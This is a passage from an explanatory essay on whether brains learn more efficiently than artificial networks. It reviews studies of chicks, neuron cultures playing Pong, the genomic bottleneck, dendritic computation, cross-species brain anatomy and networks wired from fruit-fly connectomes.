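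The chicks learned from a single object to recognise it from views they had never seen, whereas machine-learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to recognise objects.

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) trained vision transformers on the visual experience of a simulated chick. The researchers rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what the simulated chick would see as it moved around. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. The models learned without labels, by treating images close together in time as views of the same thing.

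The transformers solved the same recognition tasks as the newborn chicks without needing more data. This counts against the claim that wiring matters more than training data. A vision transformer has very little built-in spatial structure, since every image patch can exchange information with every other, yet it learned from what one chick could see. Its reputation for needing huge amounts of data may come partly from training on unrelated photographs, which lack the continuity of an animal's view.

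The result is narrower than the title suggests. The researchers used simulated views because they could not record what the real chicks saw. To find out what the network had learned, they had to fit a simple classifier to its output using labelled views, whereas the chicks showed what they knew by walking to one side. Telling objects apart is also a small part of what a chick's visual system does.

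*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), from the same laboratory, found that chicks do not have to learn object permanence, the expectation that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Eight chicks raised in a world where no object ever passed behind another still behaved as if they had this expectation. Eight others grew up with objects that moved to a different place whenever they were hidden. They saw thousands of these events and no normal ones, yet they too searched as if hidden objects stay where they are.

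Sixteen chicks is a small sample, but the chambers collect a lot of data on each bird by recording it around the clock. The second group is more informative, because a network that learned only from those views would presumably come to expect objects to jump. The chicks must have had their expectation before they hatched, and it persisted despite everything they saw.

### Neurons in a dish

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that neurons in a dish could learn to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. They grew human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes in a system called DishBrain. Some electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was, and the cells' firing in other areas moved the paddle. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a short, regular signal. When it missed, they received several seconds of irregular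 stimulation. The researchers expected the neurons to adjust their activity to avoid unpredictable input.

Within five minutes, the cultures were keeping the ball in play for longer, while cultures that received no feedback did not improve. Critics objected strongly to the claim that the cells showed "sentience" in the journal that had published the study. That dispute does not affect the comparison with machines, which depends on how quickly the cells improved.

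Khajehnejad, Razi and Habibollahi (2024), in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, compared neuron cultures with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding good results. They gave three well-known algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, the same amount of real playing time as the cultures. The cultures did better on several measures of play.

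An algorithm given the whole screen must first learn which pixels are the ball, while the cells receive the ball's position through electrodes. Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore repeated the test with several kinds of input, and the cultures still learned faster than all three algorithms.

The comparison does favour the neurons in another way. All three algorithms date from the 2010s, and their designers expected them to play for many hours, so a few minutes of Pong tests them where they are weakest. A2C and PPO also discard most of their experience soon after using it. Newer algorithms that build a model of the game need much less practice. A culture can improve quickly and still play poorly, while the algorithms can learn to play Pong very well with enough time.

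Neurons grown in a dish have lost the layout of the brain they came from, or never had one, and form new connections with one another. If they do learn faster than artificial networks, the brain's evolved wiring plan cannot be the reason. The advantage would have to come from the cells themselves, for instance from how their synapses change with use.

### Did evolution do the training?

The usual reply to these comparisons is that evolution did much of the training before birth, so a child's 60 million words are only the last stage of a very long process.

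The size of the genome limits what a child can inherit. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives its length as about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four letters, so it carries two bits:

3.2 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 0.8 gigabytes

Olin-Ammentorp's low estimate for the strengths of all the brain's synapses is 59 terabytes, about 74,000 times the size of the genome. A list of which neuron connects to which would be even larger. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so recording the target of each of 100 trillion synapses would take 450 terabytes, over 500,000 times the size of the genome. With the high synapse count, the factor is more than five million. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also puts the mismatch at a factor of a million or more.

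A genome cannot list the brain's connections, so it has to contain rules for making them, such as one that connects cells of one type to nearby cells of another type. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew attention to this limit in 2019 and called it the genomic bottleneck.

A rule can describe a network using far fewer numbers than a list of every connection strength. Suppose 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others, which makes a million connection strengths. Each unit has a serial number of 10 binary digits, and a tiny network takes the serial numbers of two units as input and calculates the strength of the connection between them. With 20 inputs, 30 units in the middle and one output, the tiny network needs only 630 connection strengths of its own, about 1,600 times fewer than the network it describes. However, it can only produce connections that follow some pattern.

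In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a small "genome" network generated the connections of a larger one. The larger network had to judge whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones and, in a second task, whether a signal matched an earlier one. It did as well as a network trained directly, although its connections followed a much simpler pattern. The experiment shows that compact rules can produce useful wiring, but the tasks were simple, so it leaves open how much of human reasoning could come from such rules.

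The genome therefore supports the wiring claim. Evolution can influence a newborn's learning only through what the genome builds, and patterns of connection are a large part of that. For example, the chicks' belief in hidden objects is an inherited bias that contrary data did not remove. But the genome also sets the types of cells, the rules by which synapses change, and the feelings of reward and discomfort that steer learning, and the head start could come from any of these.

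Evolution used vast amounts of experience to find its rules, which gives some support to those who credit data, but the comparison with pretraining is weak. The larger DeepSeek model's parameters take up 0.8 terabytes even at four bits each, a thousand times the size of the genome. Pretraining fills a model with words and facts, and a genome has no room for anything comparable. Evolution's contribution looks more like choosing an architecture and a training method, which AI engineers also do. A model's token count leaves out their decades of failed experiments, so if evolution's trials count as the child's data, those experiments should count as the model's.

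The genomic bottleneck also limits the claim that wiring matters more than training data. If the genome cannot specify most of the brain's individual connections, growth, chance and experience must determine them. Much of the detailed wiring in an adult brain is a product of experience, the brain's equivalent of training data.

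## What anatomy shows about size, wiring and single neurons

Much of an adult brain's wiring comes from experience, but anatomists can measure it regardless of its origin. The popular explanation that the brain is efficient because its neurons have dense, non-linear connections is at most partly right. The claim that each neuron connects to thousands of others is wrong for the brain as a whole. Single neurons do more than add up the signals they receive, but it is much less clear how far the brain relies on this.

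### Many connections, low density

Although a human neuron has thousands of synapses, it connects to only a tiny share of the brain's neurons. One with 10,000 synapses, each on a different cell, would reach roughly one ten-millionth of the brain's 86 billion neurons. In a standard layer of an artificial neural network, by contrast, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

The density of connections depends on how much tissue one examines. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* gives figures for a "barrel", a module about 0.3 millimetres across in the part of a mouse's cortex that processes touch. A barrel has about 2,000 neurons and 3 million synapses. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, are 90 per cent of the total, and each connects to 15 to 25 per cent of the other neurons in the barrel. Inhibitory neurons,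 which make other neurons less likely to fire, each connect to 50 to 60 per cent. So on average, about 24 per cent of the possible connections exist, with about three synapses each.

The density is far lower in a larger piece of cortex. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* describes a computer reconstruction of a region of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses:

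14.2 billion ÷ (4.2 million)² ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08 per cent

The true share must be lower, because several synapses often connect the same two neurons and some synapses carry signals from outside the region.

| Tissue | Neurons | Share of possible connections |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse barrel | 2,000 | about 24% |
| Region of rat cortex (model) | 4.2 million | at most 0.08% |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion | at most 0.000014% |

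Density falls down the table because the number of synapses per neuron stays in the thousands while the number of possible partners grows enormously.

In a given block of sensory cortex, fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons whose branches overlap form a synapse, according to a 2022 study by Udvary and colleagues cited in *Sparse connectivity enables efficient information processing in cortex-like artificial neural networks* (Fruengel and Oberlaender, 2025). The 24 per cent figure for a barrel is much higher, probably because it counts pairs that connect anywhere, and two neurons can overlap in many blocks but connect in only one.

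Fruengel and Oberlaender also tested whether low density helps a network learn. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits and varied the share of possible connections that were present. The networks were recurrent, so units could send signals back to one another, as neurons in cortex do. After one pass through the training data, networks with 20,000 units and 10 per cent of the possible connections got 90.3 per cent of the test digits right, compared with 77.5 per cent for fully connected ones. With only 500 training examples and as many passes as they needed, the sparse networks reached 70.1 per cent and the dense ones 40.3 per cent.

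The advantage disappeared when the networks had the full training set and about 80 passes through it, or when signals could only flow forward. In networks of 500 units trained on the 500 examples, the dense version scored 66 per cent and the sparse version 57. A density of 10 per cent is also closer to that of a single cortical barrel than to that of a whole brain. The experiment suggests that low density can improve sample efficiency in large recurrent networks, at least on simple tasks. It doesn't support the idea that the brain learns well because its connections are dense.

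### How a dendrite computes

A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. In an artificial unit, only the connection's strength determines how much a signal adds to the total, but in a neuron the signal's effect also depends on where on the dendrites it arrives and what is happening nearby.

The main reason is a type of channel called the NMDA receptor, found at many excitatory synapses. It lets current through only when the synapse has received transmitter and the voltage around it is already raised. At rest, magnesium ions block the channel. When several neighbouring synapses are active together, they raise the local voltage, which clears the magnesium from more channels and raises the voltage further. With enough active synapses, the branch produces a large voltage jump that lasts tens of milliseconds.

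Simulations of neurons use a standard formula for the share of channels that are free of magnesium:

B = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.28 × e^(−γV))

V is the voltage in millivolts, and γ sets how steeply the channel responds to it. If γ is 0.06, raising the voltage from −70 to −30 millivolts increases the share from 5 to 37 per cent, about sevenfold. If γ is 0.08, the share rises from 1.3 to 24 per cent, about nineteenfold. A steeper response therefore makes the branch behave more like a switch.

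Suppose four signals, P, Q, R and S, each activate 20 synapses on a neuron with such branches. P and Q arrive on one branch, and R and S on another. A branch produces its jump when at least 35 of its synapses are active, and the neuron fires only if a branch jumps. P and Q together make the neuron fire, and so do R and S. P and R together also activate 40 synapses, but the neuron does not fire because each branch has only 20 active synapses.

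No single artificial unit can do this. For the unit to fire for P with Q and for R with S, the strengths of each pair must add up to at least its threshold, so all four must add up to at least twice the threshold. But for it to stay silent for P with R and for Q with S, the same four must add up to less than twice the threshold. The task needs a small network with one unit for each branch and another to combine them. *Dendrites and Efficiency* similarly describes parts of the dendrite as semi-independent units with their own thresholds.

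Moving Q's synapses to the other branch would change what the neuron responds to without changing which neurons connect. Dendritic computation is therefore part of architecture and connectivity geometry, but not topology. It could also save energy, because signals use energy and a neuron that does the work of several units needs fewer of them.

### How large a network it takes to imitate one neuron

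One way to measure the complexity of a neuron is to train an artificial network to imitate it. Beniaguev, Segev and London did this in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), starting with a detailed simulation of a rat neuron from layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex. They sent random signals to its synapses, recorded its voltage and spikes, and trained networks to predict both from the same signals, millisecond by millisecond.

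The simplest standard model of a neuron adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated this model almost perfectly. Imitating the simulated layer 5 neuron took seven layers of 128 units, which explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the neuron's voltage. The version published in 2021 gives the number of layers needed as five to eight. With the NMDA receptors removed from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough.

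This is where the claim that one neuron is worth hundreds of artificial ones comes from. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research centre where Beniaguev worked, puts the figure at 600 to 900 units. But the number depends heavily on the kind of network used to imitate the neuron. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) imitated the same simulated neuron to the same standard with four designs.

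| Imitating network | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Network used by Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million |
| LSTM, an older general-purpose recurrent network | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron | 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with inputs grouped into branches | 8,000 |

The ELM neuron has 10 to 20 internal memories that fade at different speeds, and a small network that combines them with the inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues' network has no such memory, so it has to work out the state of the neuron it models from a long record of past inputs. Most of its 10 million parameters seem to compensate for this lack of memory.

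Carlsmith reached the figure of 10²¹ operations per second by assuming that every neuron needs a network as large as the one Beniaguev and colleagues used. If operations fall in proportion to parameters, using the smallest ELM neuron instead reduces the figure to about 10¹⁸, which is still ten times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

### Human neurons and rat neurons

In July 2026, the same laboratory's comparison of human and rat neurons reached the press. Steigman (2026) wrote in *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, a press release for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, that human neurons can perform significantly more complex computations than those of other mammals. Dolan (2026) took the findings in *The secret to human cognition* as evidence that human abilities might come from the cells themselves and not just from their number.

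Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues published the paper behind these reports in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An earlier version, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, contains the full method. They simulated 12 human and 12 rat neurons, using the shapes of real cells, with three of each species from each of four cortical layers. They adjusted the random input so that every neuron fired about once a second. Then they trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict, for each millisecond, whether the neuron would fire. The worse the network did, the higher the neuron's complexity score:

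score = ½ × log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC))

AUC is the probability that the network scores a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random millisecond without one. A neuron that fires once a second has about a thousand empty milliseconds for every spike. The quantity inside the logarithm is therefore roughly the number of empty milliseconds that the network scores higher than the millisecond with the spike.

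The rat neurons had an average score of 0.22, or about 3 such mistakes per spike, and the human neurons averaged 0.38, or about 6. Every human neuron scored higher than every rat neuron. The lowest human score was 0.31 and the highest rat score was 0.25, according to *FCI neuron TCNs*, a Hugging Face page with the trained networks and their scores. However, AUC was above 0.99 for both species, so by this measure the same small network imitated all 24 neurons fairly well. The study shows that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat ones. It compared only these two species, although the press release refers to mammals in general.

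The human neurons seem to be harder to imitate for two reasons. The first is that their dendrites are larger. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives a total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human neurons in layers 2 and 3, compared with 5.5 millimetres for rodent ones. Total dendrite area alone accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the scores. The second is that human synapses have more NMDA receptors, and these respond more steeply to voltage. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every neuron rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank but did not disappear. On a simulated human branch with human synapses, the response turned steep at about 35 active synapses. With rat synapses, it stayed proportional to the number of active synapses up to 50.

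Aizenbud and colleagues also report that four features of shape explain 88 per cent of the variation and 23 features explain all of it. The second result means nothing, because a formula with 23 features and a constant can fit any 24 numbers exactly. The 88 per cent figure is probably too high, since they picked the best four of 58 features.

Cortical thickness may explain some of the size difference between human and mouse neurons. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, human cortex is over 2.5 millimetres thick and mouse cortex about 1.2. Most of these neurons send a dendrite up to the top layer in both species, so a human neuron has to be longer to reach it. Human dendrites also branch more than those of macaques and marmosets, which scaling up alone cannot explain.

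### Whether the brain uses this complexity

A system can be hard to imitate without doing anything useful. The path of a leaf in the wind is hard for a network to predict, but few people would say the leaf is computing. The imitation studies show how complicated a neuron's response can be when it receives random signals. Signals in a living brain have patterns, and the neuron may usually respond to them in a simple way.

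*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel, 2023) tested this with a simulated neuron from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. The neuron received 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs that fired as they would in an animal running round a track. A model with two layers of simple units explained 96 per cent of the variation in the neuron's voltage, and more complicated models did little better.

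The remaining few per cent included the effects of fast spikes inside the dendrites. These spikes appeared at the cell body as very small bumps in the voltage, but the bumps had a large effect on when the neuron fired. Even the deeper models explained less than 70 per cent of the bumps' variation. Kim and colleagues also found that the type of measure used in the imitation studies could not distinguish a neuron with these dendritic spikes from one without them, because a neuron is silent in almost every millisecond. Other measures could distinguish them. The score used to compare human and rat neurons may therefore miss part of what dendrites do.

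If a neuron's branches worked as separate units, they should often be active when the rest of the neuron is quiet. Recordings from living animals mostly don't show this. *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making* reports that in motor cortex, while animals made decisions by touch, dendrites in layers 2 and 3 showed almost no independent activity and those in layer 5 showed little. *The dendritic engram* reports that most imaging studies have found the activity of dendrites and cell bodies to be highly correlated during behaviour. These findings count against the idea that each neuron regularly runs many separate calculations, but they don't rule out dendritic computation, because a branch that makes its neuron fire would also be active at the same time as the cell body.

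*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) models a neuron's activity using recordings of other neurons. The method uses only the relationship between each input neuron and the output neuron, one pair at a time, and builds the least structured model consistent with those relationships. This model adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, as a classic artificial neuron does. If it predicts a neuron well, the neuron's dendrites may be capable of much more than they usually do. But the recorded neurons used as inputs may not include the cells that actually connect to the one being predicted.

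Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested whether complex units are worth having. They built networks of ELM neurons with a fixed number of parameters, which they could use for more neurons or for more complex ones. Networks with moderately complex neurons performed best. When the main layer had four times as many parameters, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25. On this evidence, both the very simple units of most AI models and extremely complex ones waste parameters. However, the tests were small. The tasks were adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character in 100 million characters of Wikipedia.

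These results make it plausible that dendritic computation is part of the brain's advantage, though probably a modest part. The strongest claims, such as the 600 to 900 units per neuron, describe what a neuron could do when driven with random signals. Nobody has shown that a brain would reason worse, or use more energy, if its neurons only added up their inputs.

### Size and wiring across species

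An animal can have more neurons than a person without being more intelligent. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. But about 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex weighed about twice as much as a human cortex but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a human cortex.

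Humans have more cortical neurons than elephants but fewer than the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) estimated that the whale has about 37 billion. Either pilot whales are more intelligent than anyone has shown, or intelligence depends on more than the number of cortical neurons.

Long-range connections are one candidate. *Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) argues that rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) have four different brain architectures, and that the steps between them are changes in design, not size. White matter, the bundles of fibres that link distant parts of the brain, takes up a larger share of larger brains, so they spend more of their space and energy on communication. For example, if white matter volume grew with the power 1.2 of the volume of tissue it connects, each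 doubling of that tissue would multiply the white matter by about 2.3.

Wack also describes a rule that relates the number of ion channels to the size of a neuron and holds in nine of ten mammal species. Human neurons are the exception, with fewer channels than the rule predicts. Wack interprets this as saving energy in each cell, which the brain can use for long-range fibres. The saving fits the wiring claim well, but the article is a perspective proposing a theory, and one exceptional species cannot show what the saved energy was used for.

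Local wiring differs between species too. *Of mice and men* compares computer reconstructions of layers 2 and 3 in mouse and human cortex. The human neurons are much more thinly spread, but they form more complex networks, with more and larger groups in which every neuron connects to every other. The best explanation was that human dendrites branch more densely near the cell body; the number and size of the neurons could not explain the difference. This is good evidence that wiring depends on more than size, but the connections are inferred from the shapes of the cells in a model, and the study did not test what the networks can do.

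### Size and wiring across people

Comparisons between people are narrower, because everyone has the same basic brain plan. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) pooled 88 studies with more than 8,000 people in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Volume therefore accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). On a test with the usual standard deviation of 15 points, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3.6 points higher, on average. Nave and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, found a slightly smaller correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 people who took a reasoning test.

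Studies of brain networks have found both much larger correlations and none at all. Most scan people's brains at rest and treat two regions as connected if their activity rises and falls together. In *Efficiency of functional brain networks and intellectual performance*, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2009) scanned only 19 people and found that those whose networks had shorter paths between regions tended to score higher on an IQ test, with a correlation of −0.54 between path length and score. Kruschwitz and colleagues (2018) found no link between scores and global efficiency, a closely related measure, in 1,096 people.

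Measures that use the whole pattern of connections predict intelligence better than brain volume does. Dubois and colleagues (2018), in *A distributed brain network predicts general intelligence from resting-state human neuroimaging data*, used data from 884 people to train a statistical model on the links between all pairs of brain regions, and tested it on people left out of the training. Its predictions correlated at about 0.45 with their intelligence scores, which accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation, over three times as much as volume does.

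That ratio overstates the case for wiring. It compares volume, a single number, with a model that could choose among tens of thousands of links. The links also show which regions are active together, which can happen without an anatomical connection if a third region drives both. And the pattern of activity in a resting brain partly reflects what the person has learned.

Every comparison in this field has the same difficulty, which is that the possible causes vary together. Humans have over 400 times as many brain neurons as rats, along with larger dendrites, longer fibres, lives about 30 times as long, and years of conversation and schooling. With only two species, any of these differences could explain the result equally well. Adding more species helps only a little, since mammals with larger brains also tend to live longer and grow up more slowly.

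Schooling can raise test scores and change how brain regions work together, and poor childhood nutrition can reduce both brain growth and scores. Wiring and scores could therefore be correlated even if wiring had no effect on reasoning. Isolating the effect of wiring would require experimentally rewiring human brains, which nobody can do.

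## Artificial networks wired like a fly's brain

Researchers can rewire a computer copy of a fruit fly's brain, which they can't do with a human brain. Anatomists have mapped the neurons and synapses of several whole fly brains. Such a map, called a connectome, can serve as the plan for an artificial network with one unit for each neuron and a connection wherever the fly has one. This is called a connectome-constrained network. In the usual version, researchers fix which units connect and let training set the strengths of the connections. They then shuffle the connections, train the shuffled copy in the same way and compare the two.

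A connectome gives the connections between neurons and the number of synapses in each, but not how excitable each type of neuron is, how strong a single synapse is or how fast synapses change (Liu, 2026, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*). Researchers have to guess these quantities or set them by training. The networks in this section are therefore artificial networks with a fly's wiring, not simulations of a fly.

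### What a shuffle destroys

The usual shuffle is degree-preserving rewiring, which makes many swaps like the one in the ring of ten units. Each swap picks two connections and exchanges their targets. Four units are enough to show what a swap destroys. Suppose units A, B, C and D have the connections A→B, B→A, C→D and D→C. Swapping the targets of A→B and C→D turns them into A→D and C→B.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
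|---|---|---|
| Connections | A→B, B→A, C→D, D→C | A→D, B→A, C→B, D→C |
| Connections into and out of each unit | one in, one out | one in, one out |
| Two-way pairs | two | none |
| Groups | two separate pairs | one ring of four |
| Steps from A to C | no route | two |

The swap kept every unit's number of connections, but it broke both two-way pairs and joined two separate groups. It can also change the length of the wiring. If A is next to B and C is next to D, but the two pairs are far apart, all four connections are short before the swap and two are long after it.

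A shuffled connectome has gone through many thousands or millions of such swaps. Neurons with many partners still have many, but the partners are close to random. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), which shuffles a fly larva's connectome, lists features that this shuffle does not preserve, including the blocks formed by cell types, the division between the brain's two halves, and the two-way connections. If a fly's wiring outperforms its shuffled copy, any of these features could be the reason.

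### Addition and simple sentences

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) found the largest advantage for a fly's wiring on tasks that flies never face, in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. They used the connectome of one adult male fly's brain and nerve cord, which has 166,700 neurons and about 25.6 million connections, or 0.09 per cent of those possible. Each connection had one trainable strength that started at a random value, and nothing else in the network was trained.

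The addition task covered all 5,151 sums of two whole numbers totalling 100 or less. The researchers trained each network on 3,584 of them and tested it on 792 others. Sums such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 always went into the same set, so a network could not pass the test by remembering a reversed sum. Four runs with the fly's wiring averaged 92.8 per cent correct, and eight runs on three shuffled copies of that wiring averaged 67.9 per cent. The worst run with the fly's wiring scored 78.8 per cent, better than the best shuffled run at 72.5 per cent.

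In the language task, a separate network had to describe what a fly's legs might feel, using a vocabulary of 100 words. Signals to the neurons that serve the leg sensors represented events, such as strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement on the right front leg. Cho and colleagues built each test from two scenes with the same events in opposite orders, plus the correct description of each. The network passed only if it gave each correct pairing of scene and description a higher probability than either wrong pairing. Random guessing would pass one test in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orderings of four scores meet this condition.

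| Test | Fly's wiring | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Language, average of four placements | 61.6% | 44.2% |
| Language, one placement, 20 shuffled copies | 71.4% | 46.6% |

The fly's wiring did best at all four placements, the choices of which neurons receive the words and which give the answers. In the larger comparison, it beat all 20 shuffled copies, the best of which scored 58.9 per cent. If the fly's wiring were no better than a shuffled one, it would come first among the 21 networks about 5 per cent of the time. Its score was about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean of the copies, a wider gap than that figure suggests.

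Part of the gap could still come from how the researchers chose their settings. They developed the method at the placement in the last row, where the fly's wiring led by 26 points in the comparison with four shuffled copies. Its lead at the other three placements was 12 to 16 points. If they adjusted the settings until the fly's wiring worked well, they gave it an advantage over the shuffled copies.

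Cho and colleagues also trained a dense network of 5,058 units with every possible connection between them, which gave it about as many connection strengths as the fly's network. It passed only 8.7 per cent of the language tests, which is worse than guessing, because a network that prefers the same description for both scenes scores zero. This is not strong evidence for the fly's wiring, since the dense network had 33 times fewer units and ran with settings developed for the sparse network. The shuffled copies scored 44.2 per cent, so about two-thirds of the fly network's lead over the dense one came from having many sparsely connected units, whatever their arrangement. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the dense network matches the fly's only in its number of connection strengths.

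The most obvious difference between the fly's wiring and its shuffled copies is that the fly's has far more two-way connections. About 30 per cent of the fly's connections have a counterpart running in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5 per cent in the shuffled copies. A two-way pair lets activity return to its source after two steps, which might help a network remember the order of events until it has to describe them. The shortest routes from the leg sensors to the output neurons are also longer in the fly's wiring, averaging 2.6 steps compared with 1.4 in the shuffled copies.

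Cho and colleagues did not test either explanation. They suggest comparing the fly's wiring with copies that keep its two-way connections, groups or route lengths. Until someone does this, we can't rule out that a random network with 30 per cent two-way connections would do as well as the fly's. The experiment is good evidence that topology can matter a great deal when the units, data and number of connections stay the same, but weaker evidence that the fly's particular topology is special.

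### An advantage that disappeared

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, got a different result using flyvis, an existing model of the fly's visual system. The model has 45,669 units and about 1.5 million connections but only 734 trainable parameters, because the connections share them. The task was to identify the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman began with a comparison that strongly favoured the fly's wiring, then corrected the comparison's flaws one by one.

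| Starting point | Control network | Control's error minus the fly network's, after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers already trained on the fly's wiring | random connections | 0.184 |
| Same untrained numbers | random connections | −0.002 |
| Same untrained numbers | one shuffled copy | 0.0003 |
| Same untrained numbers | five shuffled copies | 0.002 |

In the first row, the random network used numbers that earlier training had fitted to the fly's wiring. The fly wiring's advantage disappeared when both networks started untrained. The fly's wiring had also seemed to need much less activity, which would matter for energy use. That advantage shrank when both networks started from the same point and disappeared when the control network kept each neuron's number of connections.

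However, Dhiman trained the networks for only 5 or 10 steps on a single batch of 12 clips, whereas the original flyvis model had about 250,000 training steps on a related task. After five steps, the networks' errors were about 0.52. A network that always answered zero would have an error of 0.5, if the software averaged the error over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual. Both networks may therefore have learned almost nothing when Dhiman compared them.

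Dhiman's shuffled copies also kept most of the original connections. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections, and each swap moves two, so at least two-thirds stayed in place. The true share is probably about 72 per cent, because random swaps pick some connections more than once. Cho and colleagues made five swaps per connection, which left only 0.6 per cent of the original connections in place.

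The error advantage had already disappeared in the comparison with the random network, which shares almost no connections with the fly's, so the incomplete shuffle cannot explain its disappearance. The incomplete shuffle does weaken the finding about activity, which depended on the shuffled copies. Dhiman acknowledges both limits. The experiment shows that the fly's wiring gave no head start in the first few steps, but it could still give a large advantage, or none, after full training.

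Dhiman's point about starting conditions has held up better. Liu tested it on flyvis with a control whose correct result was known in advance. Reflecting every connection turns the wiring by 180 degrees, and the turned network can do nearly as well as the original if the part that reads out its answer turns too. But when Liu ran the turned network with settings trained on the original wiring, its error was 32 per cent higher than the original's. A network with scrambled connections was only 7 per cent worse, even though scrambling destroyed the filters it uses to detect motion. The turned network still ranked below the scrambled one after 20,000 steps of retraining, so a good wiring can look worse than a bad one if it starts from another wiring's settings.

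### A controller for a simulated fly

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, gave the connectome a task closer to its natural one. Their network, FlyGM, controls the body of a simulated fly as it walks, turns and flies. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, rather than by training, and used the chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits. Training adjusted several numbers describing each neuron, along with small networks that bring in sensory information and send commands to the body. FlyGM first learned to imitate an existing controller and then improved through rewards.

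The researchers measured how far the fly's heading was from the target, in degrees.

| Controller | Walking straight | Sharpest turn |
|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| FlyGM with all connections equally strong | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Shuffled copy, all connections equally strong | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Plain network with four layers | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| Random connections | 11.3 | 125.4 |

Jin and colleagues compare the full FlyGM with the shuffled copy, but the copy had no information about connection strengths, so the second row is a fairer comparison. In the sharpest turn, the wiring reduces the error from 13.6 to 11.0 degrees and the strengths reduce it from 11.0 to 8.3, so each accounts for about half of the difference.

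Jin and colleagues also report better "sample efficiency", meaning that FlyGM needed fewer training updates to imitate the existing controller. It did not use less data, since all the networks learned from the same recordings. FlyGM also takes longer than the plain network to compute each movement and uses more memory. A fly's nervous system evolved to move a fly's body, so good steering is weak evidence that the same wiring would help with reasoning.

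### Wiring under a budget

The studies so far treat long and short connections alike. In a real brain, long connections take up space and use more energy, so evolution may have favoured a less capable network that needs less wire. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, tested this with a connectome of 139,255 neurons. They fed pictures in through a model of the fly's eye, let the signals travel three steps through the network, and read the answer from neurons in the fly's learning centre.

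They estimated the amount of wire by multiplying the distance between each pair of connected neurons by the number of synapses between them, then adding up the results. For example, three synapses between neurons 0.1 millimetres apart use 0.3 millimetres of wire, as much as one synapse between neurons 0.3 millimetres apart. A network with many short connections can therefore use the same amount of wire as one with a few long connections.

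Correig-Fraga and colleagues compared the connectome with four randomised networks on two tasks, telling circles from stars and deciding which of two colours had more dots.

| Randomised network | What it keeps from the fly | Accuracy compared with the fly's wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Free | number of outgoing connections per neuron | higher |
| Pruned | total length of wire | higher |
| Length-matched | total length and the mix of short and long connections | slightly lower |
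| Partner-matched | each neuron's partners, but with different numbers of synapses | slightly lower |

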